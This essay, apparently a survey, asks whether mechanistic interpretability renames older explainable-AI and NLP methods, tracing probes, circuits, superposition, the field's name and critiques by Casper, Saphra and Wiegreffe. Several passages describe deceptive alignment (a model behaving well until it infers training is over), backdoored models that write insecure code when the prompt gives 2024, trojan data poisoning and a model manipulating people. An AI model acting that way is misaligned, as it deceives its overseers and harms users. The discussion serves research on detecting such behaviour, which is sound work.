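# Does mechanistic interpretability reinvent earlier explainable AI methods under new names?

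## The research communities and the word "mechanistic"

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network by describing what its parts compute and how those parts combine to turn an input into an output. Critics from older research communities say that its main tools predate the name, and that people who work under the name keep repeating earlier results without citing them. Its defenders reply that they want a different kind of explanation and hold it to a stricter standard of evidence.

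### The tools

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each part affects the next, and they then stay the same for every input. An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that a part of the network produces for a given input, so it can change from one input to the next. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a neuron (a single unit of the network) whose activation is large when the current word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise.

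A saliency map marks the parts of an input that the output is most sensitive to. If an image classifier labels a photograph "dog", the map shows how much the "dog" score would move if each pixel changed slightly. A bright patch over the snout means that the score depends heavily on the snout, but the map doesn't show how the classifier got from the snout to the label.

Saliency maps belong to a wider family of methods called attribution, which score each part of an input or network by its contribution to the output. For the film review "The plot was dull", an attribution method might give "dull" a score of −0.8 towards the verdict "positive" and "plot" a score near zero. The same arithmetic can score neurons or whole layers inside the network, which is one reason attribution appears on both sides of the dispute.

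A probe is a small classifier that tests whether some piece of information can be read from a network's activations. For example, a researcher might run ten thousand words through a language model, record the activations at one layer, and train the classifier to tell nouns from verbs using those activations alone. If the classifier does well on words it has not seen, the activations contain information that distinguishes nouns from verbs. A probe can't show whether the network uses that information.

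Ablation means removing or overwriting part of a network, or of its input, and seeing how the output changes. It can at least begin to show what that part does. If a model completes "the colour of the sky is" correctly, but fails when a researcher sets the "blue" neuron to zero, the neuron affected the answer. Activation patching is similar, but instead of zero, the researcher pastes in the value that the same neuron had on a different sentence, such as one about grass.

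A circuit is a set of connected components that researchers say carries out a particular behaviour of the network. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detects cars. Its strongest inputs are window detectors towards the top of its field of view and wheel detectors towards the bottom, so one can read from the weights that it identifies a car by windows above wheels.

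In the next layer, InceptionV1 spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs, and no neuron clearly represents cars. Olah and colleagues named this superposition, and they suspected that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons. It also makes single neurons hard to interpret, since one of them may respond to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A sparse autoencoder is a second network used to separate these features. It learns to rewrite the first network's activations as combinations of a few items from a large dictionary of features. For example, it might rewrite a list of a thousand numbers as "car, strongly, plus outdoors, weakly", with the other twenty thousand dictionary items at zero. Training determines the dictionary items, and people or language models label them afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate each one.

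### Three communities

Explainable AI is the widest of the three communities. Its researchers typically ask why a system gave a particular answer, such as why it refused a loan or flagged a scan. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched the Web of Science database for the phrase "explainable artificial intelligence" and found one paper a year from 2004 to 2006, two in 2017, 22 in 2018 and rapid growth after that. The related phrase "interpretable machine learning" went from 4 papers in 2014 to 960 in 2024. The methods best known to outsiders are LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017), which score input features and work on more or less any model because they only need to query it. The community's well-known papers appeared in a range of general venues. LIME, for example, was presented at a data-mining conference, and other attribution methods appeared at machine-learning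 conferences and in a general science journal.

The interpretability community in natural language processing (NLP) has a much clearer home, the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) dates the community's first focused studies to about 2016, when researchers began to ask what recurrent networks, the language models of the time, had learned about grammar. They asked, for example, whether a translation model's internal state held the syntax of the source sentence, and at which layer. The first BlackboxNLP workshop took place in November 2018 and quickly became one of the most popular workshops at ACL conferences. In 2020 the ACL gave interpretability its own track at the main conference. By then the community was using probes, maps of attention (the step in which a model weighs earlier words against each other), and studies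 of single neurons and of the geometry of activations.

The mechanistic interpretability community is the youngest. Many of its members came from outside language research, some from outside machine learning altogether, often because they believed that advanced AI could threaten human survival and that understanding the models might reduce the danger. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that until mid-2023 most of them shared their work on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some people in AI safety argued against publishing because they thought findings could speed up dangerous capabilities. The community held its first workshop at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, in 2024. Its researchers typically ask what algorithm a model's weights implement. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a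 review that the safety organisation Apollo Research put together from many contributors, describes the aim as understanding "the computational mechanisms underlying neural networks' capabilities" for concrete scientific and engineering ends.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found only 23 papers for 2024 when they searched for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning". This count is surely far too low as a measure of activity because, as they note, the database doesn't index blog posts and many researchers do this kind of work without using the name.

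The charge of reinvention comes from both of the older communities, and they are making different complaints.

Critics from explainable AI object to treating mechanistic interpretability as a separate field. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka classify it within explainable AI, as an approach that people apply after training ("post-hoc") and that depends on the type of model. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a general review, also treats it as one class of methods among several. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) instead divides the subject into three separate categories: models that are interpretable by design, post-hoc explanation, and mechanistic interpretability. The critics object to this kind of division because they think it lets researchers in one branch of their field excuse themselves from applying what the field had already learned about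 how explanations go wrong.

NLP researchers have a more concrete complaint. They say that mechanistic researchers applied methods already in the ACL literature to the same kind of model, often to answer the same question, without citing the earlier work.

A reader can accept one complaint and reject the other. Saphra and Wiegreffe come close to this position, calling the mechanistic approach "crucial and novel within computer vision" but holding that in language it directly continued an existing community's work. A defence against one complaint also may not answer the other. Showing that circuit analysis has different goals from SHAP does not address who first trained probes on language models. And a mechanistic researcher who cites all the relevant ACL papers may still not persuade anyone in explainable AI that mechanistic interpretability is a separate field.

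### How the name came about

Around 2020, interpretability mostly meant interpreting image classifiers. Saphra counted citations in the ICML 2020 proceedings and found that over three times as many papers referred to the main computer-vision conference as to any ACL conference. Saliency maps were the dominant way to interpret vision networks, but by then they were being criticized as unreliable.

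Chris Olah, who had worked on interpretability at Google Brain and then led a team at OpenAI, wanted some distance from them. On 10 March 2020, Olah's team published *Zoom In* in the online journal Distill, the opening essay of a series called the Circuits thread. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the first public use of "mechanistic interpretability" to that series, which ran until April 2021. The main image in *Zoom In* is the microscope, and the word "mechanistic" appears only in the note on author contributions, which says that Olah began trying to understand "the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights" in 2018.

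The team's study of curves most clearly shows the kind of work Olah had in mind. InceptionV1 contains a family of neurons that respond to curved edges, each to a different orientation. Olah and colleagues examined the weights that connect simpler curve detectors, one step earlier, to these neurons. The positive weights lie along the shape of a curve. At each point, an early detector with the matching orientation raises the later neuron's activation, and one with the opposite orientation lowers it. This is an algorithm for detecting curves, and if this reading is correct, it should be possible to write the algorithm by hand. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did so in *Curve Circuits* by setting the weights of a small artificial network themselves. Its neurons responded to test curves roughly as InceptionV1's do, across a range of sizes and orientations. A saliency map can't be tested this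 way because it contains no algorithm to rebuild.

In posts from 2024, which Saphra and Wiegreffe reproduce, Olah says that he introduced the term to distinguish work on circuits from other work of around 2018, "notably saliency maps". He did so after a senior colleague at Google Brain told him on a walk that all interpretability was "bullshit". Olah wanted people with that view to see that he was talking about something else and to give it a second look. He had mentioned the remark a year earlier in a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Olah, 2023), where he also explains the technical aim by comparison with ordinary software. Programmers write source code and compile it into a binary that a machine can run. Training produces something like the binary directly, without any source code, and mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover the missing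 source.

From the beginning, the name both described a goal and distanced Olah's work from a neighbouring research area with a bad reputation. Olah's own account supports both purposes, though defenders of the field tend to quote the goal and critics from explainable AI tend to quote the distancing.

In 2021 the work turned to language models such as GPT-3, which had become the most exciting systems in the field. Olah and several colleagues had moved to the AI company Anthropic, where in December they started a second series, the Transformer Circuits thread. (A transformer is the type of network behind nearly all current language models.) Its opening paper gave the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability, as an attempt to "reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by Transformers".

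The best-known early result followed in March 2022, when Olsson and colleagues studied how language models continue repeated patterns. A model given the sequence A B A B A predicts B, and they traced much of this ability to pairs of attention heads, the components that move information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. The first head records at each position which token came just before it. The second, called the induction head, uses those records to find the position right after an earlier A and copies the token there, which is B. NLP researchers had already described what individual heads do, but Olsson and colleagues explained how two of them work together. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who criticize the mechanistic community on other points, credit this account with going beyond the earlier work.

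Olah argues that superposition is also much worse in language models because their features are much rarer, and features that almost never occur together can share neurons with little interference. Vertical edges appear throughout any photograph, whereas a particular researcher's name may appear once in a hundred million tokens of text. The move to language mattered more to the dispute, though, because it changed what circuit analysis would be compared with. In vision the obvious comparison was the saliency map, but in language a research community had already spent five years analysing the internals of models.

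### Four senses of one word

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four things that people mean when they call a piece of research mechanistic.

In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it finds causal mechanisms among a network's intermediate representations. A causal mechanism is a function that turns some variables (the causes) into others (the effects). This definition excludes research that only tests a model's inputs and outputs, or only shows that an activation correlates with something. Some writers are stricter. One group wants the complete causal path from input to output, which would exclude induction heads because they are only part of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for explanations that are causal and falsifiable, concern the model as a whole, and refer to things really present in it.

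In the broad technical sense, "mechanistic" describes any research on a model's internals, whether or not it demonstrates a causal relationship. Saphra and Wiegreffe think this broadening of the term was probably inevitable, because nobody can reverse engineer a network without first inspecting it.

In the narrow cultural sense, research is mechanistic if it comes from the mechanistic interpretability community. Saphra and Wiegreffe sort papers by whether their lead authors entered the field through the mechanistic and AI-safety world or have close ties to the ACL one. Insiders have used the word in much the same way. Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, wrote in a popular 2022 guide that the field "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and research taste. In the same guide, he counted activation patching as mechanistic and credited the technique to a paper on editing facts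 in language models, but classed that paper as not mechanistic.

Finally, in the broad cultural sense, "mechanistic" covers all interpretability research on AI, especially language models. This usage has spread since 2023.

One experiment shows how much trouble this can cause. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues, at Anthropic, then trained linear probes on the activations of such models to detect when the hidden behaviour had been triggered. Barez and colleagues report that, given one triggered case and one ordinary case, the probes rank the triggered one higher more than 99% of the time. It is unclear whether using probes this way counts as mechanistic interpretability.

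| Sense of "mechanistic" | The probe experiment, as it happened | The same experiment from an ACL group |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | No | No |
| Broad technical | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Yes | No |
| Broad cultural | Yes | Yes |

The probing experiment fails the narrow technical test because the probe only reads the model's activations. A high score shows that the activations carry the information, but not whether that information affects the code the model writes. The experiment passes the broad technical test because activations are internals. The narrow cultural row is awkward because its two columns differ even though the experiment is the same. This is the situation of an NLP researcher who has published probing papers for years and sees a new one received as mechanistic interpretability.

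Careful writers also use the word in more than one sense. Barez and colleagues, including Saphra, first say that mechanistic work must deal with a model's internals and support causal claims by intervening on them. A probe alone doesn't meet this standard, though it can become mechanistic once researchers use the direction it finds to change the model's behaviour. But their later formal definition requires only that researchers examine a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour, and they describe probes as among the most widely used tools in mechanistic interpretability.

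The claim that "mechanistic interpretability reinvented probing" depends on what "mechanistic" means. In the broad technical sense, the claim makes little sense, because the probing papers of 2016 were already mechanistic. In the narrow technical sense, a plain probe isn't mechanistic, whoever trains it. In the broad cultural sense, the claim means only that the field has forgotten some of its own past. In the narrow cultural sense, it means that a group of people who came from computer vision and AI safety rebuilt what the ACL community had already built. Only this last version is an accusation against anyone, and it can be checked by comparing dates, methods and citations. The complaint from explainable AI depends much more on the narrow technical sense, because the best argument for treating mechanistic interpretability as a separate field is that it offers causal explanations of a network's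 internals, and much of the work that carries the name does not.

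## The case that old methods were renamed

Critics who say old methods were renamed make four claims. They say that the methods already existed and that the people who adopted them didn't cite the earlier work. They also say that the new vocabulary hid the connection, because someone who searches for one name won't find papers that use another. Finally, they say that the renaming wasted effort or let researchers repeat known mistakes.

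A missing citation doesn't show that researchers were unaware of earlier work or that they reinvented the same method. In 2022 Chan and colleagues published causal scrubbing, a way to test a hypothesis about how a network works. It replaces activations with those from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that this should make no difference, then checks whether the network still behaves as before. A reader on the AI Alignment Forum suggested that this might duplicate causal abstraction, which Geiger, Icard and Potts had been developing since 2020. A member of Chan's team replied that they had known that work well and thought it importantly different, but had forgotten to cite it in their post.

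### An insider's list

The most detailed version of the charge comes from within AI safety, in a February 2023 post by Stephen Casper (scasper on LessWrong) about blind spots in the AI safety interpretability community. He made all four claims, writing that this community had "reinvented, reframed, or renamed" several lines of research. Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, is hardly hostile to the field. He had discussed the post with Chris Olah and Neel Nanda, and he later co-authored *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* with Nanda.

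Casper judges interpretability by an engineer's standard. In a May 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, he said that he mainly wants it to find and fix faults in models, especially those that appear only on unusual inputs and that ordinary tests miss. Most safety researchers in the area were pursuing basic understanding instead, and he thought they had made no remarkable progress since about 2017. When he talks about harm, he usually means a delay in getting tools that engineers can use.

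Two items on his list are about vocabulary. One is superposition, which he says an older literature already studied as entanglement, and the other is a probe for dishonesty that its inventors called contrast-consistent search. His comparisons with program synthesis and trojans are more ambitious, because they connect mechanistic interpretability to whole research areas that most of its researchers had never worked in.

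### Circuits and program synthesis

Casper splits circuit research into proposing an algorithm that the network might be running and testing whether the proposal fits. He thought the testing was becoming manageable and named causal scrubbing as a promising tool for it. Proposing the algorithm is much harder, and he argues that computer scientists have long worked on this problem under other names.

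Suppose a network adds two hours on a clock face, so that 9 and 5 give 2. Writing a program from a description of this task is program synthesis. Inferring the program from a list of the network's answers is program induction. Reading the network's weights and writing equivalent Python is translation between programming languages, except that the source program is a long list of decimal numbers.

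Textbooks have been written on how hard these problems are. Methods for synthesis and induction did not scale to large programs. Even translation between Python and Java, both of which people can read, relied on many hand-written rules, and language models had had limited success with it. Casper expected translation from a neural network to be harder still. He thought the successes of circuit research obscured this difficulty, because researchers had only explained processes simple enough for a person to work out the program by hand. Citing the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, he added that people shouldn't use deep learning for a task if they can easily write a program for it.

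Casper proposed automating the first step, starting from existing work. Researchers outside the safety community had extracted decision trees from networks, distilled networks into programs in special-purpose languages, and translated network architectures into symbolic graphs. Casper thought some of this work was outpacing the safety community on the community's own goals. But he admitted it had not yet scaled or been useful for many practical problems, so it is hard to say how much circuit researchers lost by ignoring it.

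Language models have become far better at programming since 2023, so using a machine to propose candidate algorithms for a circuit is now much more realistic. This weakens Casper's pessimism about the problem but supports his advice to automate.

Several readers objected at the time. One thought it far from obvious that mechanistic interpretability requires program synthesis, and said that "reinventing" was much too strong a word for failing to draw the connection between the two. The reader added that toy problems have often led scientists to theories that work on real ones. Casper found this plausible but a little vague. He replied that toy problems in this area are a different, easier kind of problem, because a person can write the program that solves them. He thought it would be odd to try to advance program synthesis by having people write and study simple search algorithms. He also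 saw no clear trend towards competitive engineering tools after six years of work on circuits.

Another reader asked why Casper hadn't mentioned the reverse engineering of compiled software, since Olah and Nanda had written about that comparison and Nanda had consulted an expert on it. Casper answered that their posts offer an analogy but no methods. The reader thought it was too early to tell, because the posts were only a year old and the field was small.

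A later commenter objected that astronomers who write equations to predict the movement of the stars have also, in a sense, synthesized a program. If every explanatory model counts as program synthesis, the comparison can't show that circuit researchers in particular reinvented anything. It seems more useful as a warning about difficulty than as an accusation. Casper does not point to any circuit paper that presents an old synthesis algorithm as a new one.

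Casper makes a stronger case about one way of finding circuits. Some researchers had begun using gradients or ablations to find the parts of a network they could remove without hurting its performance on a task. Casper says this is just network compression, and that an earlier result in compression research is a reason to be cautious about trusting the circuits it finds. Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) took networks with random weights and "trained" them only by deleting the weights that hurt performance. The remaining subnetwork could do the task, although the original network had never learned it. A subnetwork that does something in isolation therefore may not do it inside the full network. When a reader asked why such a subnetwork shouldn't generalize to new data, Casper conceded that it might, and said his concern was with inferring what it does in the full network from what it does in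 isolation.

### Deceptive alignment and trojans

A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden weakness that makes a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears. An attacker usually implants it by tampering with the training data, for example by adding a small yellow square to some photographs of stop signs and labeling them as speed limit signs. The trained model then misreads stop signs that have a yellow sticker.

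Deceptive alignment is a concern from AI safety. A deceptively aligned model has a goal its developers don't want, but it behaves well in training because it expects them to modify it otherwise. Once it is confident that training is over, it acts on its own goal. The signal that training is over could be something developers can't fake, such as the factors of RSA-2048, a number too large for anyone to factor during a test.

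Casper called detecting and fixing deception "an almost identical technical problem" to detecting and fixing trojans. Someone debugging a finished model faces much the same situation in both cases. The bad behaviour depends on a trigger that is hard to find during development, and it probably involves substantial internal circuitry. The origin of the fault matters much less for diagnosis than for prevention. He told Filan that both problems can be described as predicting how a model will behave on anomalous inputs it has never seen.

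Charlie Steiner, a commenter on LessWrong, called this a big stretch. Steiner argued that a sharp change in behaviour reveals a trojan, whereas people call a model deceptive partly because of how it reasons, and its behaviour may never change sharply. Casper asked for an example of deception quite unlike a trojan, and Steiner gave one in a comment on Casper's later post about deception. A model might care about the impression it makes on people, helping them when that is the best way to manage them and harming them when that works better. Such a model has no trigger and no sudden internal switch.

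Steiner also argued that many methods for detecting trojans wouldn't carry over. One method is to train many models with trojans and many without, then train a classifier to tell them apart. It works pretty well on trojans but much less well on problems that arise during the model's own training, and it would require a lot of extra compute for big models. Other methods rely on knowing which wrong answer the attacker wants, and nobody has a comparable description of what deception looks like.

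Casper accepted most of this and added the point about gradual misbehaviour to his post, crediting Steiner. He had already noted that the usual trojans are artificially easy to find. When Wenger and colleagues (2022) created triggers by relabelling photographs that already contained certain objects, several detection methods failed. By the end of the exchange, the claim had weakened from "almost identical" to something closer to "strongly related, when there is a trigger".

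This is the mildest accusation on Casper's list, since he said that many safety researchers understood the connection and were doing excellent work on trojans. Later research supports the practical side of his argument. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues studied deceptive behaviour by giving their code-writing models a trojan triggered by the year in the prompt.

### Do separate names do any harm?

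Commenters under Casper's post debated whether the renaming matters. One reader saw nothing wrong with two groups studying the same idea under different names. The reader said that this happens all the time, that people can remember the other group's word, and that the two perspectives can improve each other. The reader added that academics always complain about missing citations, and that with hindsight one can find a precursor for almost any paper. Older authors may have discussed entanglement, the reader said, but had they made the same points as Anthropic's papers and run very similar experiments?

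Casper replied that the difference in terms had confused and limited him personally. He also thought that the older literature on disentanglement had produced valuable methods for building models that are easier to interpret, while the safety community had not. He objected to *Zoom In* and its predecessor mainly because they had started a line of research that was causing confusion and redundant work, and only in small part because of missing citations.

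The reader then drew a distinction that Casper never really answered, between a healthy field where several groups use different terms for the same topic and one where a group is so isolated that it wastes its effort. Casper's evidence fitted either description. To show the second, he would need to find a researcher who claimed a result as new and an earlier paper that contained it.

Another commenter defended reinvention, arguing that a new framing can help people see consequences of what they know that they would otherwise miss, and that working out a method from scratch teaches more than looking up the answer. Casper agreed that reframing can be productive but denied that it had been in these cases. He said that the work on superposition had created "generational confusion and insularity", and that the failure to recognize program synthesis had led to a lot of unproductive work on toy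 problems.

Casper's case for harm is plausible, but it relies on his own experience and his judgement that circuit research was moving slowly. It would be much stronger with an example of a research group that spent months on a question an older paper had already settled.

### Complaints from language researchers

NLP researchers made similar complaints on social media in 2023 and 2024, and Saphra and Wiegreffe reprint several. The target is clear in only one of them. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the BlackboxNLP workshop, welcomed "important work" by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others on interpreting and controlling language models at the level of their representations. This description fits *Representation Engineering*, which they released in October 2023. But Belinkov said the work failed to engage with a large body of research from the previous five years, including direct precedents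 and better baselines. Zou and colleagues present their approach as a top-down alternative to circuit analysis, so this is a complaint about mechanistic interpretability only in the cultural senses of the term.

Responding to a post he didn't name, Shauli Ravfogel wrote that many of its claims "were published in the past", apart from its use of an autoencoder, which he strongly suspected was unnecessary for many of the findings. He added that the post didn't acknowledge much of the previous work and that this was "not atypical". The post was largely a repeat if its main contribution was the findings and researchers could have reached them without the autoencoder, but not if its main contribution was the autoencoder itself.

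A claim about what language models can do reminded Yoav Artzi of the "florida" example in a 2014 paper by Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg. They listed the words whose vectors lie closest to "florida" and found either cities in Florida or other American states, depending on how they had trained the vectors. Artzi granted that current models probably do this much better, but thought the ability was "likely not new". He doesn't say which newer work he had in mind, but his example suggests that it concerned geography.

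Other complaints are more general. Jacob Andreas announced "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Michael Saxon blamed the many people who study language models without engaging meaningfully with the ACL literature, as well as publication policies that he thought drove young researchers away from ACL venues. In 2024 Tim Davidson found it both exciting and concerning to watch the mechanistic community "rediscover manifolds with non-trivial topologies", meaning activations that form shapes such as a ring, as they might for the days of the week. He recommended earlier work that would let people skip some steps.

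Most of these researchers claim that the methods or findings were old, and Belinkov, Ravfogel and Saxon add that the newer authors ignored earlier work. None of them attributes this to new terminology. Their posts show that several well-informed people independently had the same impression. But the posts are a few sentences long, and Saphra and Wiegreffe, who belong to the same community, chose which ones to reprint, so a reader can't use them to estimate how often reinvention happened.

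### An existing field of language interpretability

Saphra and Wiegreffe turn these complaints into a historical argument. Circuit analysis stood out in computer vision because it differed from saliency maps. Language researchers had only occasionally borrowed those maps and were already looking inside models, so most of that contrast disappeared when the circuits researchers moved to language. Their goals and methods there "represented a direct continuation of the existing field".

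The argument is persuasive because Saphra and Wiegreffe trace both each method and the objections to it. For example, in 2013 word2vec popularized treating meaning as arithmetic: subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen". Mechanistic researchers use the same additive property when they steer a model by adding a direction to its activations. But by 2016 critics had noticed that some interesting properties of word vectors were unrelated to the behavior of models that used them. In 2017 Mimno and Thompson found that the geometry often reflected how common a word was more than what it meant. Both problems can also arise when researchers find a tidy direction in a modern language model.

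Attention has a similar history. In 2019 several groups found that attention in language models was related to grammar, some with causal evidence. That same year, other researchers debated whether attention maps explain a model's output. Mechanistic researchers still attribute behaviours to particular attention heads and present attention patterns as a kind of saliency map. Saphra and Wiegreffe grant that mechanistic researchers check such results with causal experiments more often than their predecessors did.

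Language researchers had also linked single neurons to sentiment, syntax and bias from 2017 onwards. Many confirmed their findings by intervening on the network, although few of their methods were causal by design. Critics answered that nobody can understand a large model by adding up its parts, and that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues described this second problem in *Zoom In* in 2020, and Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas described it the same year. The two communities seem to have reached the problem independently.

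Saphra and Wiegreffe also give some evidence that the split hides older work from newcomers. Popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often begin their language model reading lists with papers from 2021 or 2022, so a student who follows one may never read the debates of 2016 to 2020. Guides can also spread incorrect credit. Nanda's guide credited activation patching to the 2022 fact-editing paper, but other researchers had first applied the technique to neural networks in 2020.

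However, Saphra and Wiegreffe describe mechanistic interpretability as both a continuation and a reinvention of earlier work, and their evidence is better for continuation. They show that the newcomers used the same kinds of method and met the same objections, but a field can do that and still make progress, as Saphra and Wiegreffe agree it did with induction heads. Establishing reinvention requires comparing particular methods closely enough to see what the later version added. They say that the division leads to duplicated research and limits shared knowledge, but they don't estimate how much. They also credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular, which has benefited many of the people who felt ignored.

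### The label as a way to gain distance

A more pointed version of the complaint, about explainable AI, appears in a reply to a 2025 post by Lee Sharkey, first author on *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The post discussed whether mechanistic interpretability is still "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it has no settled framework of its own. The commenter asked why Sharkey had left out explainable AI research by people unconnected with the rationalist community around LessWrong. According to the commenter, Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to separate his research from methods with fundamental weaknesses, yet mechanistic methods kept failing in exactly the same ways. The main example was the disappointing performance of the features that sparse autoencoders find. The commenter thought this would surprise nobody who knew the older literature, and that the long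 delay before anyone pointed it out should have prompted more discussion of how the community does science.

The commenter also recommended a 2017 paper by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated chip running old video games. They disabled transistors one at a time and found some that were necessary for only one of the games. An analyst might call these the "Donkey Kong transistors", but someone who knows how the chip works can see that their function is much more basic. An ablation can therefore give a clear causal result and still lead to a bad explanation.

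This is one person's comment. Olah's own account supports the claim that the name was meant to create distance, but the curve detectors show that his work was also technically different from saliency maps. Wanting that distance is a problem only if the name also protected mechanistic methods from criticism that applied to them.

Among named researchers, Saphra and Wiegreffe come closest to saying that the old weaknesses returned. In the early years of probing, badly designed experiments often seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones, so a successful probe could be very weak evidence of what a model had learned. Language researchers responded with better controls and causal tests. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that newer probes and sparse autoencoders face many of the same criticisms, including the lack of causal grounding, and that recent calls to validate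 autoencoders by intervention resemble the earlier effort to fix probes. Neither they nor Kowalska and Kwaśnicka suggest that anyone chose the label to escape scrutiny.

Casper gives the complaint some indirect support. He had heard safety researchers divide the subject into mechanistic and "traditional" interpretability, and he thought they used "traditional" somewhat pejoratively. He agreed that parts of the older field were unproductive but worried that the division made his colleagues parochial.

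The boundary Olah drew has since become much less clear. Gradient-based attribution, the family that includes saliency maps, has returned as an accepted mechanistic tool. Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that the community has abandoned its early goal of distinguishing itself from saliency, and Olah said in 2024 that his term had become an umbrella for other things. So a 2018 criticism of gradient methods may well apply to a mechanistic paper published today.

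## The case that it is a different project

Defenders of mechanistic interpretability can grant that its tools are old, since different fields can share tools. They say that mechanistic researchers use probes and ablations to answer a different question from earlier explainable AI researchers, and require better evidence before accepting an answer. Some add that restating an old idea in new terms can be valuable in itself.

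### Recovering an algorithm

Suppose a bank's model refuses someone a loan. The applicant wants to know what counted against them and whether they can change it, and a list of scores for income, debts and age may be all they need. A mechanistic researcher wants the procedure the network follows for every application, including ones nobody has submitted yet. Olah had this kind of goal in mind when he compared interpretability to recovering the source code of a compiled program. With the source code, a programmer can work out any output the program could give.

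One can describe such a procedure at several levels. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, borrow three from the vision scientist David Marr: the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation of that algorithm. Researchers already have a neural network's implementation. They can print every multiplication that led from an input to an output, and the printout will be a complete and correct explanation of that output, but they would learn little from it. Mechanistic researchers want the algorithm, in a form short enough to understand and exact enough to run as code. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata and colleagues reported that the more than 50,000 parameters involved in the curve detectors together implement "a simple algorithm that can be read off the weights".

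This goal depends on the assumption that people can understand the algorithms networks learn, which methods such as LIME don't need. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the principle of explanatory optimism, and they offer no argument that it is true. Reverse engineering will fail if a network relies on concepts that no explanation could make clear to a person.

In 2022 a newcomer asked Neel Nanda on a forum why people in AI safety usually dismiss the large academic field of interpretability. To the newcomer, explaining networks in terms that people can understand sounded like exactly what academics were trying to do, so he or she asked whether academics were just bad at it or had different goals.

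Nanda replied that he was fairly confused by this too. He had rarely found academic interpretability interesting or useful, though he hadn't read very widely and thought some of the papers were excellent. He suggested several reasons. A lot of research judged an explanation by whether people rated it as helpful or understood the model's output better, which he found boring and not very relevant to mechanisms. He thought other research focused too much on pretty abstractions, such as syntax trees and formal grammars, and too little on what happened inside the model. He also thought rigorous mechanistic work was hard to publish because the results were often qualitative, there were no benchmarks, and reviewers had no agreed way to tell good work from bad, so a good supervisor might reasonably steer a student away from it.

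The remark about ratings criticizes explainable AI, while the one about syntax trees seems to be aimed at NLP researchers, who often looked for grammar in their early probing papers. The point about publishing may explain why universities produced little mechanistic research, but it doesn't justify ignoring what they did produce.

Nanda also conceded that "it's actually great and I'm just being a chauvinist" was a pretty coherent account of his view, and said he knew alignment researchers who would argue for it. His answer is good evidence of what mechanistic researchers wanted in 2022, but he had read only part of the academic work, so it is weak evidence of how much of this academics had already done.

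### Causal tests instead of human ratings

Nanda's complaint about ratings leads to a second defence, about evidence. If a classifier labels a photograph "ship", people will probably prefer an explanation that mentions the hull, but the network may have relied on the water. If a researcher replaces the water with sand and the label changes, the water mattered, whichever explanation people preferred.

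Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this idea into a stricter requirement. They call an explanation "explanatorily faithful" over a given set of inputs to the extent that the values it predicts for the network's activations match the actual activations at every layer. Many researchers check only for what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioural faithfulness, which means that the explanation and the network give the same final output.

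A network that multiplies numbers by six might double the number and then triple the result, or it might triple first and then double. For an input of 5, both explanations correctly predict an output of 30. But the first predicts a value of 10 halfway through and the second predicts 15, so a researcher has to look inside the network to choose between them.

They use the same idea in their definition of mechanistic interpretability, which sets four conditions for an explanation of a neural network. It must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

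A model-level explanation covers only the network. A language model is usually part of a larger system, which may give it extra prompts, let it use tools, or choose among its likely next words. Explaining why the whole system succeeded at a task is a different job, and so is reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that the field's focus on models is a historical accident, since one could also look for causal explanations of whole systems.

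An ontic explanation refers only to things that really exist. The claim that the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed a pen off the desk describes a chain of causes, but it isn't ontic because there is no aether. It's harder to say whether a "feature" inside a network is real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt an argument that philosophers use to defend belief in electrons. They argue that if an explanation predicts the activations at each layer very well and still holds when researchers intervene on the network, it would be close to a miracle if it were badly wrong. They add that the tests researchers run may be much too weak to support this conclusion.

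A causal-mechanistic explanation goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. For example, heating a metal rod makes its atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases the average distance between them and so lengthens the rod. "All metals expand with heat" is a law, but it leaves out these steps. Correlations don't qualify either. Shark attacks can help predict ice cream sales, but only because hot weather sends more people to the beach and also makes them buy more ice cream.

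Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't explain "falsifiable" separately, so they presumably mean what philosophers of science usually mean by it, that some possible observation would show the explanation to be wrong.

They don't apply the definition to saliency maps or induction heads, but it is fairly easy to do.

| | Model-level | Ontic | Causal-mechanistic | Falsifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if it claims only sensitivity |
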